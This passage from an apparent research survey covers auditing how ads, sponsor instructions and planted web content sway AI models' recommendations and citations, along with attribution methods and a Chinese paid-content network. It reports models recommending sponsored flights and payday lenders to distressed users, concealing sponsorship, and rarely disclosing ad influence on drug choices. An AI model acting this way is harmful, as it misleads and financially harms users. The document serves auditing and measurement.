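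The researchers matched the open models' runs with and without the table request. In 465 pairs the model recommended the sponsored flight only without the request, and in 6 pairs only with it. The rate of sponsored recommendations was therefore lower with the request by (465 − 6) / 1,000, or 45.9 percentage points.

Despite the paper's title, the table may not explain much of the improvement. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well on the open models. Even an assistant with no sponsors should recommend a cheaper flight to a user who asks for the cheapest one. To isolate the table's effect, researchers would have to ask for a table without mentioning a preference for low prices.

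The request to disregard sponsorship is more informative because it doesn't mention price. It reduced the rate from 46.9% to 3.7%, so the sponsorship instruction probably caused most of the expensive recommendations. A control arm would still be better evidence, since the request may make a model avoid the sponsored airline, which would push the rate below what it would be with no sponsors.

An operator could also try to protect users with instructions in the system prompt. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues found that similar instructions worked on many models but backfired on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of runs.

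### Payday loans

In a more serious test, users described financial distress, and the system prompt told the model to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended a payday lender 71% of the time. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 runs, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

The replication used a simple keyword search that counted an answer as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count too. Maier and colleagues inspected 30 random answers and concluded that this inflated the counts by less than 2%. But 30 answers are too few to show that, because even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be as high as 10%.

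That would still leave a very high rate of promotion. Maier and colleagues argue that comparison tables wouldn't help these users, because people in distress can't shop around. They may be right, but they added the four requests only to the flight question, so nobody has measured whether a request to disregard sponsors would help a user who needs a loan.

### When the scorer gets it wrong

Both studies used language models to score most of the answers. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the scoring from the description in Wu and colleagues' paper, they made three mistakes that produced plausible but badly wrong numbers:

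- They limited the scoring model to 64 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. One scorer, gpt-oss-120b, used up this allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program labelled every run "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results for GPT-3.5 had led the researchers to expect about 65%.
- Some open models returned their answers in a data field meant for reasoning. The program looked only in the usual field, saved an empty answer and never scored the real one. This lowered the rate at which models appeared to bring up sponsored flights.
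- The scorer read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning often repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners:" from the system prompt, and the scorer took this as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of the expected 96% or so.

All three mistakes made the models look better than they were. A scorer that recognised only 4.7 of every 65 sponsored recommendations would measure a true steering effect of 50 points as less than 4.

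The scorers' results still differed after these mistakes were fixed. On the same 1,000 answers from the open models, GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, gpt-oss-120b 65% and GPT-4o mini 71%. Their results differed even more on concealment, with GPT-4o classifying 33% of answers as concealing the sponsorship and gpt-oss-120b 5%.

The table request lowered the rate by about 46 percentage points with GPT-4o as the scorer and 69 with GPT-4o mini, because the starting rates differed. The rates after the request stayed between 1.0% and 1.9% regardless of the scorer. Maier and colleagues' claim that the results for the user's requests don't depend on the scorer is therefore true of the rates after the table request, but not of the size of the reduction.

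Newer models aren't necessarily reliable scorers either. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare pairs of answers that differed only in the position of an advertisement. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

Auditors can catch most of these problems with little effort. They can have people label about a hundred answers from each arm and compare those labels with the scorer's. They should also report how many answers were empty or "unclear", because a program that counts these as "not recommended" can make a technical failure look like a reassuring result.

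### Drug advertisements

In the flight experiments, the model had instructions to favour sponsors. Omar and colleagues tested whether an advertisement could influence a model without such instructions, in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. According to Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, the researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options were the same in both versions.

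In the main experiment of *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, Jeannot (2026) had models choose from four drugs. An advertisement described one of the drugs but didn't ask the model to recommend it. It raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%, a steering effect of nearly 13 percentage points.

The effect varied widely between companies. Jeannot reports effects of more than 20 points for three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. The researchers used the versions available in February 2026.

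The advertisement raised the rate from 0% to 100% in four of the 396 combinations of model and case (12 models and 33 cases), or about 1%. Two of the four involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. The study's 258,559 responses make the averages for the 33 cases precise, but they are weaker evidence of how models would respond to other illnesses and drugs.

The advertisements mostly shifted choices among drugs that were all clinically appropriate. They didn't clearly increase recommendations for supplements without evidence or for clearly inferior drugs. The shift might therefore not harm a patient medically, although the advertised drug could cost more. It is still hard to justify, because an advertisement for a well-known drug probably adds little to the information the model already had about how to treat the patient.

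Readers would have trouble noticing the influence. When the models explained their choices in their own words, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement, and the rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug also repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. This doesn't prove that the models copied the arguments, because recommendations and advertisements for a drug both tend to mention its main benefits. A better comparison would be with responses that chose the same drug without seeing the advertisement.

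It's also unclear how much of the effect came from persuasion. Mentioning a drug just before the question may be enough to make the model more likely to recommend it. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a "Sponsored" tag with no sales pitch slightly reduced sales. Comparing the advertisement with a neutral sentence of the same length about the same drug would help separate the effect of the mention from that of the pitch.

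Shoppers are unlikely to meet this exact situation now. Adthena, a company that tracks advertisements in AI search, reports in *Pharma in Google AI Mode* that it collected 50,000 US placements in Google's AI Mode between 2 and 25 August. None came from a major drug manufacturer or a leading prescription brand. Advertisements for over-the-counter brands such as Vicks did appear beside health questions.

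### What the companies promise

OpenAI promises that advertisements in ChatGPT are clearly labelled and do not influence its answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Microsoft places Copilot's advertisements below the response, but adds an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Anthropic says Claude will remain free of advertisements and that advertisers won't influence its answers.

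Advertisements and answers are less clearly separated in Google's AI Mode, where the same model writes both the answer and the "independent AI explainer" inside some advertisements. An auditor could test the claim of independence by checking whether the explainer mentions a product's known faults as often as an ordinary answer does.

An ad placed below a finished answer could still change the next answer if the system includes the ad in the conversation that the model rereads before replying. A test that asks only one question would miss this, so the auditor should ask a follow-up such as "So which one should I buy?"

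### Why answers with and without advertisements differ anyway

Collecting a few thousand ChatGPT answers and comparing those that carried advertisements with those that didn't is not enough to show whether the advertisements affected the recommendations. OpenAI selects advertisements mainly by their relevance to the conversation, so ChatGPT might have recommended the advertised product in those conversations anyway.

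Suppose Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand) is good at removing pet hair and advertises on ChatGPT. An auditor asks 1,000 questions about pet hair and 1,000 other questions about vacuums. ChatGPT recommends Tessivac in 30% of its answers to the pet-hair questions and 6% of its answers to the others, and the advertisement has no effect on either rate.

| | Tessivac advertisement shown | Recommended among these | No advertisement | Recommended among these |
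|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet-hair questions | 400 | 120 | 600 | 180 |
| Other questions | 50 | 3 | 950 | 57 |
| All questions | 450 | 123 (27.3%) | 1,550 | 237 (15.3%) |

The answers with advertisements recommend Tessivac 12 percentage points more often, even though the advertisement did nothing.

Comparing answers to the same question would remove this error but might introduce another. If the system that selects advertisements also uses the answer, a Tessivac advertisement becomes more relevant when the answer happens to recommend Tessivac. The recommendation would then cause the advertisement, and the comparison would overstate the advertisement's effect on recommendations. The comparison could also understate that effect if the system avoids advertising a product that the answer has already recommended.

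### A randomised test of separation

The solution is to assign the advertisements at random. For each conversation, the system would show either no advertisement, one for a relevant product such as Tessivac, or one for something unrelated, such as a language course. The auditor would then ask the same follow-up question in all three arms and count how often the assistant recommends Tessivac. The rates might look like this:

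| Arm | Tessivac recommended in the second answer |
|---|---|
| No advertisement | 20% |
| Unrelated advertisement | 21% |
| Tessivac advertisement | 29% |

The Tessivac advertisement has a total effect of 9 points. Based on the result for the unrelated advertisement, about 1 of those points could come from having any advertisement in the conversation, which leaves 8 for the content of the Tessivac advertisement. The auditor should also count warnings about Tessivac's faults, since an advertiser could benefit from a missing warning even if the recommendation rate stayed the same.

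A small test that finds "no significant difference" wouldn't confirm OpenAI's promise. The auditor should decide in advance how large an effect would matter and collect enough answers to rule it out. With a recommendation rate of about 20%, reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes around 3,100 independent answers per arm.

OpenAI could run this test itself or let an independent auditor run it, because OpenAI controls which advertisements appear. Outside researchers can already run a similar experiment by inserting the three kinds of advertisement into a conversation through the API. Like the drug study, that would show how the model responds to advertisements in its input, but not whether ChatGPT's advertisements reach the model.

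An outside auditor could get closer by working with a real advertiser. The advertiser would switch its campaign on or off at random every half-day for a month while the auditor keeps asking the same questions. The auditor must compare all answers from the "on" periods with all those from the "off" periods, whether or not they displayed the advertisement, because looking only at answers that displayed it would bring back the relevance problem.

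This test needs many answers. If the advertisement appears in 10% of conversations during the "on" periods and raises Tessivac's rate from 20% to 30% in those conversations, the overall rate rises only from 20% to 21%. Detecting that difference takes about 25,600 independent answers per arm, compared with 290 if the advertisement always appeared. Rival advertisers may also fill the empty space during the "off" periods, in which case the test would compare Tessivac's campaign with theirs rather than with no advertisements.

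## Tracing a changed recommendation to the source that caused it

Tracing a recommendation back to its cause is harder than testing an advertisement, where the auditor knows from the start which influence to switch on and off. An assistant that recommends Tessivac (the invented vacuum brand) may have read ten or more pages first. The cause could be any one of those pages, several of them together, or something the model learned in training.

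The citations an assistant displays don't reliably show which source caused its recommendation. It might cite Tessivac's own website for the vacuum's battery life, even though it wouldn't have recommended the vacuum without a forum post that it doesn't cite.

### Citations that move

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited page supports the sentence, and faithful if the model used the page to write it. A model can produce a correct but unfaithful citation by answering first and then finding a page that agrees, which the researchers called post-rationalisation.

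Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily citations move to the wrong passage. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still available.

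The citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. These figures don't measure the total share of unfaithful citations, because a citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful.

The experiment also shows why a raw rate can mislead. In another version, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, down from 100% without the added words. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. Without that baseline, 79% to 90% would look like a huge increase caused by the added words.

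Citations may move this easily because the process that selects a model's citations can be separate from the one that produces its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to find which ones turned the citation on or off. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the document and the question contained the same name. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. If larger models work the same way, a page could win citations by naming the right product without contributing to the recommendation. However, the study tested one small model on questions about single facts.

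There is less evidence on uncited pages. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) asked a small model whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, then removed, one at a time, the ten passages it had read. They classed seven uncited passages as influential and one cited passage as having little influence. This is a single example, and their cut-off depends on the median score for each question, so it labels about half of the passages influential by design. Their score also counts any change in wording. An auditor of shopping advice should instead count how often the recommended product changes.

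### One change in a saved search

To find out what a page contributes, an auditor has to change that page and keep everything else the same. One way is frozen replay, in which the auditor saves everything the assistant found in its searches, makes one declared change, and regenerates only the answer.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, used this method in September to study which pages get cited. A GPT-5.4 agent searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions on topics such as electronics, home products and travel. The researchers looked for pairs of pages that had appeared in the same search and supported the same fact, so that the agent could reasonably cite either. They chose the pairs without seeing the pages' ranks or knowing whether the agent had cited them. In a later blinded check, a person confirmed 103 of the 113 pairs. In the other ten, the pages usually covered the same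 topic but didn't support the same fact.

For each pair, the researchers picked one page as the target and tested four versions of the saved session. The target appeared either above or below its competitor, and its text was either continuous prose or organized with headings and lists. A program checked that nothing else had changed. The model then wrote new answers with live search switched off, 452 in total.

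### Rank matters less than it seems

In the original sessions, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that came first in a search and 42.8% of those that came fifth. Search engines try to put the most useful pages first, and the agent might cite those pages more often in any position, so we can't conclude from these rates alone that moving a page from fifth to first doubles its chance of a citation.

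| Comparison | Difference in how often the page was cited | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First and fifth results, as the search returned them | 42.3 pp | not given |
| Target above or below its competitor, 113 pairs | 7.9 pp | 1.1 to 14.9 |
| The same swap with original text, 56 other pairs | 0.0 pp | −5.4 to 5.4 |

The 7.9-point effect was no longer statistically significant after Selvam and Ghosh corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

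Comparing 42.3 with 7.9 is somewhat unfair, because most of the swaps were much smaller than a move from fifth place to first. The average swap covered about two places. Applying the citation rates from the original sessions to the actual mix of swaps predicts a difference of about 20 points, so the measured effect is less than half of what the original rankings suggest, rather than a fifth.

Large changes in position may still matter. Among the ten pairs that swapped first and fifth place, the effect was 30 points, with an interval from 0 to 60. Nine such swaps in the second group showed no effect. In one of the ten pairs, which compared two US government pages about getting through passport control, the model cited the target page whenever it came first and never when it came fifth.

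The *CITECHOICE* result gives us more reason to suspect that page quality partly explains why Luo and Chen's fake brands did best on the first page.

### More citations for the same facts

The target page received about 2.7 citations per answer with prose and 0.50 more with structured text (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). The total number of citations didn't rise, and the competing page lost almost none. Structured text may also have made the agent more likely to cite the page at all, but the estimated increase of 4.5 points is uncertain (−1.4 to 10.4).

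For example, two US State Department pages both explained that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the trip. The model never cited the target page when it was written in prose, but it cited the structured version three times in one answer and four times in the other. It cited the competing page in all four answers.

Across the study, the answers included the facts that both pages supported about equally often with either version (a difference of 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.2). The model mostly cited the structured page more often for things it would have said anyway, so an auditor who counted only citations might wrongly conclude that this page had more influence on the advice.

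The structured version also differed from the prose in some of its wording. To isolate the effect of layout, Selvam and Ghosh kept the exact words of the prose version but put each sentence on its own line as a list. Across all 113 pairs, this made the model 6.7 points more likely to cite the page. But in a subset of 30 groups of questions, the list made citation 1.7 points less likely, and 8.3 points less likely when they generated those answers again. We can't tell from these results whether a list makes the model more likely to cite a page.

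Individual answers were noisy too. When the researchers regenerated 120 answers with nothing changed, 15% switched between citing the target page and not citing it. The average effect of structured text was more stable, at 0.54 extra citations in the first run and 0.55 in the second. A frozen replay removes noise from the search, but an auditor still needs many answers to measure an average effect.

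### From citations to recommendations

*CITECHOICE* measured citations, so we can't use its results to determine how much ranking or formatting changes what an assistant recommends. The method would also work for recommendations if the auditor replayed each session with and without a planted page and counted recommendations instead of citations.

The auditor would also have to decide what counts as the source. A Tessivac review might influence the answer because of what it says or because it appears on a trusted website. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that agents can strongly prefer some sources when choosing products, hotels and research papers. When the better item came from a disfavoured source, the 12 agent models they tested chose an item from a preferred source about two thirds of the time, even though it met one fewer requirement. When the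 sources were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item. Relabelling an item with a preferred source made the agents choose it more often, and hiding the source weakened the preference.

The auditor could separate the influence of the text from that of its source by testing four versions of the page, with planted or neutral text under the name of either a forum or a respected magazine. If the planted text makes the AI recommend Tessivac 5 percentage points more often under the forum's name and 25 points more often under the magazine's, then 20 of those 25 points depend on the magazine's name.

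### Removing one page at a time

When the auditor doesn't know which page to suspect, the simplest approach is a leave-one-out test:

effect of a page = Pr(recommended | all pages) − Pr(recommended | all pages except that one)

If the assistant recommends Tessivac in 60% of its answers when it has all ten pages, and in 15% when one blog post is removed, that post adds 45 percentage points to the recommendation rate. This is its effect when the other nine pages are present.

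If the auditor generated just one answer after removing each page, pages that had no effect could be mistaken for causes. Suppose the assistant recommends Tessivac 60% of the time, and removing any one of the ten pages doesn't change that rate. On average, four of the ten new answers would leave Tessivac out by chance, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the four pages removed in those tests had caused the recommendation.

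Removing a page also shortens the material and moves later pages up, so replacing it with a neutral page of the same length is again a useful control.

### When two pages make the same case

Leave-one-out tests can fail completely when pages overlap, which is likely with planted content because a seller can publish the same claim in several places. Suppose an assistant never recommends Tessivac without planted pages, but does so with probability 0.6 when it sees page A, page B or both. If it sees both, removing either one doesn't change the probability, so the test finds no effect from either page. The table compares this with the opposite case, in which neither page works without the other, perhaps because page A reports that Tessivac won an award and page B makes the award look genuine.

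| | Either page is enough | Both pages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with neither page | 0 | 0 |
| Chance with A only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chance with B only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chance with both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drop after removing A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Drop after removing B | 0 | 0.6 |
| Drop after removing both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value of each page | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When either of two pages is enough to change the recommendation, removing just one changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test attributes no effect to either page, even though together they cause the whole effect. When both pages are needed and their total effect is 0.6, removing either one eliminates the whole effect. The test therefore assigns 0.6 to each page, for a sum of 1.2, twice the actual total.

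Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, always add up to the right total. The idea is to add the pages in every possible order, record how much each one changes the chance when it arrives, and average the results. With two pages there are two orders. If either page is enough, A adds 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second:

Shapley value of A = ½ × (0.6 − 0) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.3

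By the same calculation, B also gets 0.3. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) explain in *MaxShapley* that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, pages that always contribute equally get equal shares, pages that never contribute get nothing, and a page's share for two outcomes added together equals the sum of its shares for each.

These rules divide credit sensibly, but they can give the same values to cases that need different remedies. Each page gets 0.3 in both columns of the table. Yet if a search engine removes page A, that solves the whole problem when both pages are needed and does nothing when either is enough. An auditor should therefore report the chance for each combination of pages as well as the Shapley values.

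In FORGE, altering three pages together raised the fake brand's rate by more than the sum of the effects of altering each page alone. That looks more like the second column, so removing any one of the pages might have lowered the rate considerably.

### The number of combinations

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of pages. Ten pages have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 102,400 answers. ChatGPT's API returns far more than ten pages per search on average, and each additional page doubles the number of answers needed.

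*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that calculating Shapley values exactly is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns that an approximation it uses assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents found for the same question tend to overlap. Such an approximation could go wrong when documents overlap, which is when the auditor most needs Shapley values.

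An auditor who knows which pages are planted can vary only those and collect far fewer answers. With three planted pages and seven others that stay in place, there are eight combinations, or 800 answers at 100 per combination. If the planted pages are unknown, the auditor can add pages in a random sample of orders instead of all of them, or treat similar pages as one group.

Patel and colleagues offer a much cheaper method, but it can't show that a planted page changed a recommendation. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, and a formula then divides the credit among the sources. This matched people's judgements of which sources were relevant about as well as a leading approximation of Shapley values, at less than 7% of its cost. Because the method never reruns the assistant, it would also credit a page that supported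 the answer but that the assistant ignored. This may be fine for its intended purpose, which is dividing payments between publishers.

### Removing pages at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to test many sources with few removals. They separate sources that support a statement from those that caused the model to write it, and estimate the second kind in three steps:

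1. Remove a random selection of the sources, and calculate how likely the model is to write the same statement from those that remain. Repeat this many times.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the statement from which sources were present. The fitting method pushes the weights of unimportant sources to zero.
3. Use each source's weight as its score.

Each source in the tests was usually a single sentence. In one example, the method analysed 98 sentences with only 32 random removals, whereas a leave-one-out test would have needed 98. Fewer removals are enough because a statement usually depends on just a few sources. When the researchers planted a hidden command that changed a model's answer, the method ranked that command as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

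A linear model assumes that the effects of sources add up, so it also has trouble with overlapping pages. If we fit one to the chances in the "either page is enough" example (using probabilities instead of log-odds to keep the numbers simple), each page gets a weight of 0.3. The fitted model then predicts a chance of 0.15 with neither page and 0.75 with both, when the true values are 0 and 0.6. It correctly identifies both pages as important but doesn't show that one would have been enough. Adding a term for the combination of the two pages fixes this:

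chance = 0.6 × A + 0.6 × B − 0.6 × (A and B)

Here A and B equal 1 if the page is present and 0 if it isn't. The negative last term shows that the pages overlap. With many pages, the auditor can't test every combination and has to choose pages likely to overlap, such as those that repeat the same claim.

### Why similar text isn't evidence of influence

Reruns are expensive, so some researchers estimate influence from the text alone. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) calculated an "influence score" for pages cited by ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. Words and phrases shared by the page and the answer make up 45% of the score. The rest depends on how often, how early and in how many paragraphs the answer refers to the page. The average was 0.27 for ChatGPT and about 0.06 for each of the other two. Zhang and colleagues say the score doesn't measure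 causation, but readers could easily assume from its name that it does.

Suppose ChatGPT recommends the Tessivac vacuum and writes that it has a 5,200 mAh battery and runs for 180 minutes. The manufacturer's page, four shops and two reviews may contain almost the same sentence. All seven would score well for similarity, even if ChatGPT got the figures from one shop and recommended the vacuum because of a forum post with no figures in it.

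Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, tested a related kind of similarity, between a page and the user's question. In each test, the researchers mixed exactly two documents that contained correct answers with others that didn't, then checked whether different measures could pick out the two. The results are AUC scores, which give the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen document with an answer above a randomly chosen one without. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

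| Measure | Other documents off topic (24 in total) | Other documents on topic (3 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | close to 1 | 0.444 |
| Similarity of meaning | close to 1 | 0.484 |
| Leave-one-out test | 0.829 | 0.876 |

Similarity looked almost perfect for tracing the source when tested with off-topic documents, because a document about gardening is obviously irrelevant to a question about vacuums, but it was no better than guessing with documents on the same topic. The leave-one-out test still worked with 24 on-topic documents, scoring 0.824. Shopping is much closer to the harder, same-topic case, since nearly every page in a search for robot vacuums is about robot vacuums.

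The experiment doesn't directly test Zhang's score, which compares pages with the answer rather than with the question. It also checks whether a measure finds the documents that contain answers, even though the model may not have used all of them. Still, it is good evidence that an influence measure can look excellent on easy examples and fail on realistic ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues didn't generate new answers for their leave-one-out test. They kept the original answer and calculated how much less likely the model would be to write it without a given document:

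score = (log-probability with all documents − log-probability without this one) / length of the answer

Length is the number of tokens. If a 20-token answer has a log-probability of −10 with all documents and −30 without one of them, that document's score is 1, which means each token is on average about 2.7 times as likely with the document as without it. Replacing a document with neutral text of the same length gave much the same results as deleting it.

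This method avoids the noise from generating new answers but, like ContextCite, it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed text. Researchers can get these probabilities from open models, but not from the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, which show only the finished answer.

The score also depends on the exact wording of the answer. Removing the only page that gives Tessivac's price would make an answer with that price much less likely, even if the assistant would still recommend the vacuum. The auditor could apply the formula to just the sentence that recommends Tessivac, or generate new answers and count how many recommend it.

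### What outsiders can do with a closed assistant

Outsiders may not be able to identify every page behind an AI recommendation from the sources displayed with it. In the July 2026 data from *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026), every source that the Perplexity and Gemini APIs returned was also cited in the answer, so the lists gave no information about pages that the model had read but not cited. The ChatGPT website had one list labelled as search results and another of cited sources. Only 5 of the 604 cited addresses were on the first list, so it wasn't the full set of pages from which ChatGPT had chosen its citations.

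The researchers' company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, though this result makes such measurements look less informative. They collected the ChatGPT data from the website, so OpenAI's API may behave differently. An auditor should run the same check on the API's list of retrieved pages before relying on that list.

Studying only the cited pages can also make unrelated things look related. Suppose an assistant uses half of the pages it finds, whether its answer is long or short. It cites every page it used, and in long answers it also cites the others to fill out the list. Among cited pages, the share it used is then 100% in short answers and 50% in long ones. Even with many more answers, an auditor who looked only at cited pages could wrongly conclude that the assistant is less likely to use a page when its answer is long.

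Outsiders have better options, some of which Mehri and colleagues recommend:

- **Rebuild the answer step.** The auditor can save a set of pages, give them to the model through the API with search switched off, and remove pages one at a time or in groups. This needs no model probabilities, because the auditor can count recommendations in the answers.
- **Check server logs.** If the planted page is on the auditor's own website, the log may show that the assistant fetched it just before answering. But some assistants use saved copies, and fetching a page doesn't mean using it.
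- **Plant a unique detail.** A detail like the paperweight company's invented founder can show that an answer drew on the page, but not that the page caused the recommendation. The assistant might add the detail to a recommendation it would have made anyway.
- **Switch real pages on and off.** With two planted pages, the auditor can publish neither, A only, B only or both in different weeks, in random order, and ask the same questions each week. This fills in the table of combinations for the whole assistant, including its search. The weeks have to be far enough apart for the search engine to notice each change, and control brands are still necessary.

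A rebuilt answer step may not give the same results as the real assistant, just as ChatGPT's API and website often displayed different sources in the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Even small differences in setup can affect the results. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a test in Iceland where the mix of news outlets cited changed noticeably, even though the model, questions and search tool were the same and the instructions were nearly the same.

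### Changes that a replay can't detect

A frozen replay begins after the search, so it can't show whether a change to a page would alter its search ranking. Selvam and Ghosh also edited the text that their search service had already extracted from each page. A seller who adds headings to a real page can't be sure that the assistant's own search service will preserve them.

Like FORGE, the replay can't show what the assistant would have searched for next. The agent in *CITECHOICE* could originally run up to 15 searches per question. Suppose that in a replay, an assistant recommends Tessivac in 40% of answers after reading a planted page. On the live web, it might follow up half of the time by searching for the brand. If it finds no shops or independent reviews, its rate in those cases might fall to 10%, which would make the overall rate 25% instead of the replay's 40%. If the seller has planted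 more pages for that search, the rate in those cases might rise to 70%, which would make the overall rate 55%.

The assistant may also start wording its searches differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted page. Mehri and colleagues show that any change in how often a source appears has two parts:

total change = change from different searches + change in how the assistant handles the same searches

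An outsider who sees only the answers can't separate the two.

When an auditor can intercept an assistant's searches, the Cornell Tech method of adding text to live search results avoids part of this problem, because the agent can keep searching after it reads the planted text. The auditor could run that test, save the sessions in which the agent saw the text, and replay them with and without it. If the text raises Tessivac's rate by 25 points with live searches and 40 in the replay, the later searches probably protected some shoppers.

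## Finding influence campaigns that are already running

Auditors who plant their own content know which pages are fake and when they went online. When a real seller runs a campaign, auditors have to find it first, and even a well-documented campaign may not have changed any recommendations. It would be stronger evidence if the assistant retrieved or cited the campaign's pages, or recommended the product, but neither would prove that the campaign influenced its answer.

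### Following client names through a Chinese network

The most detailed investigation comes from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*. They mapped a network of accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. Each article looks like an ordinary post, so the researchers started from two that they knew to be paid for. They had bought these themselves from a GEO vendor, to promote a company that doesn't exist. They then traced the network from the accounts that published the two articles:

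1. Collect an account's past articles, and have a language model pick out the names of likely clients from the titles.
2. Drop names that ordinary writers often mention, such as well-known brands.
3. Search the platforms for the remaining names, and list every account that has one in a title.
4. Accept an account into the network if it was active in 2025 or later and showed at least one of three signs of coordination. It promoted two or more clients, shared a title for the same client with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
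5. Repeat the process with the accepted accounts until searches turn up few new ones.

By October 2026, the researchers had accepted 3,755 accounts. They collected articles from 2,016 of these, excluded 31 real news outlets, and counted 466,357 paid promotions by the other 1,985.

Among promotions for lesser-known clients, 96% were for ordinary products and services, such as bicycles, cat food, liver pills and exam courses. The typical account on Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles were presumably meant for search engines and assistants rather than human readers. Articles that rank or recommend several products made up 16% of promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

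The accounts also posted about the same clients in the same weeks far more often than chance would explain. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used simultaneous posting as one of the signs for accepting accounts. But when they left out the accounts accepted for that reason alone, the pattern was still significant for 101 of 174 clients on Bilibili.

### How reliable is the count?

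To check the acceptance rule, a person read the full article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts without knowing which signs they had shown:

| Person's judgement | Rule accepted | Rule rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the network | 60 | 5 |
| Ordinary account | 5 | 2 |

The person agreed with the rule on 60 of the 65 accounts it accepted, or 92.3%. That is only slightly better than the 90.3% that accepting every account would have scored, because nearly all the accounts in the sample belonged to the network. The rule accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven is too few to tell how well it excludes them.

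The count of promotions is also uncertain. Only 11% of the promotions name an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified most of the rest by their wording. A person agreed with these labels for 89% of 153 articles, but the published kappa of 0.52 (a measure of agreement beyond chance) implies that they would have agreed on about 77% by chance.

The search missed some accounts. If many accounts turn up in only one search, others have probably turned up in none. Tang and colleagues used this idea to estimate that they had found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that searches for client names could reach. They therefore call their totals lower bounds, but this is true only if the rule includes few ordinary accounts.

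### From the network to the answers

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants nine questions about products and services that the network promoted, usually three times each. They then checked who wrote the pages the assistants cited.

| Share of cited pages | All nine assistants | Baidu's Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Including likely copies on other sites | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
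| Including any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The last row includes genuine news and reviews. Tang and colleagues say that every assistant cited pages attributable to the network, but for ChatGPT that claim depends entirely on this row. The ChatGPT results also came from a third-party API running GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini versions from 2024, so we can infer little from them about what ChatGPT's users saw in October 2026. The evidence is much stronger for Wenxin. Its owner, Baidu, also runs Baijiahao, which supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations.

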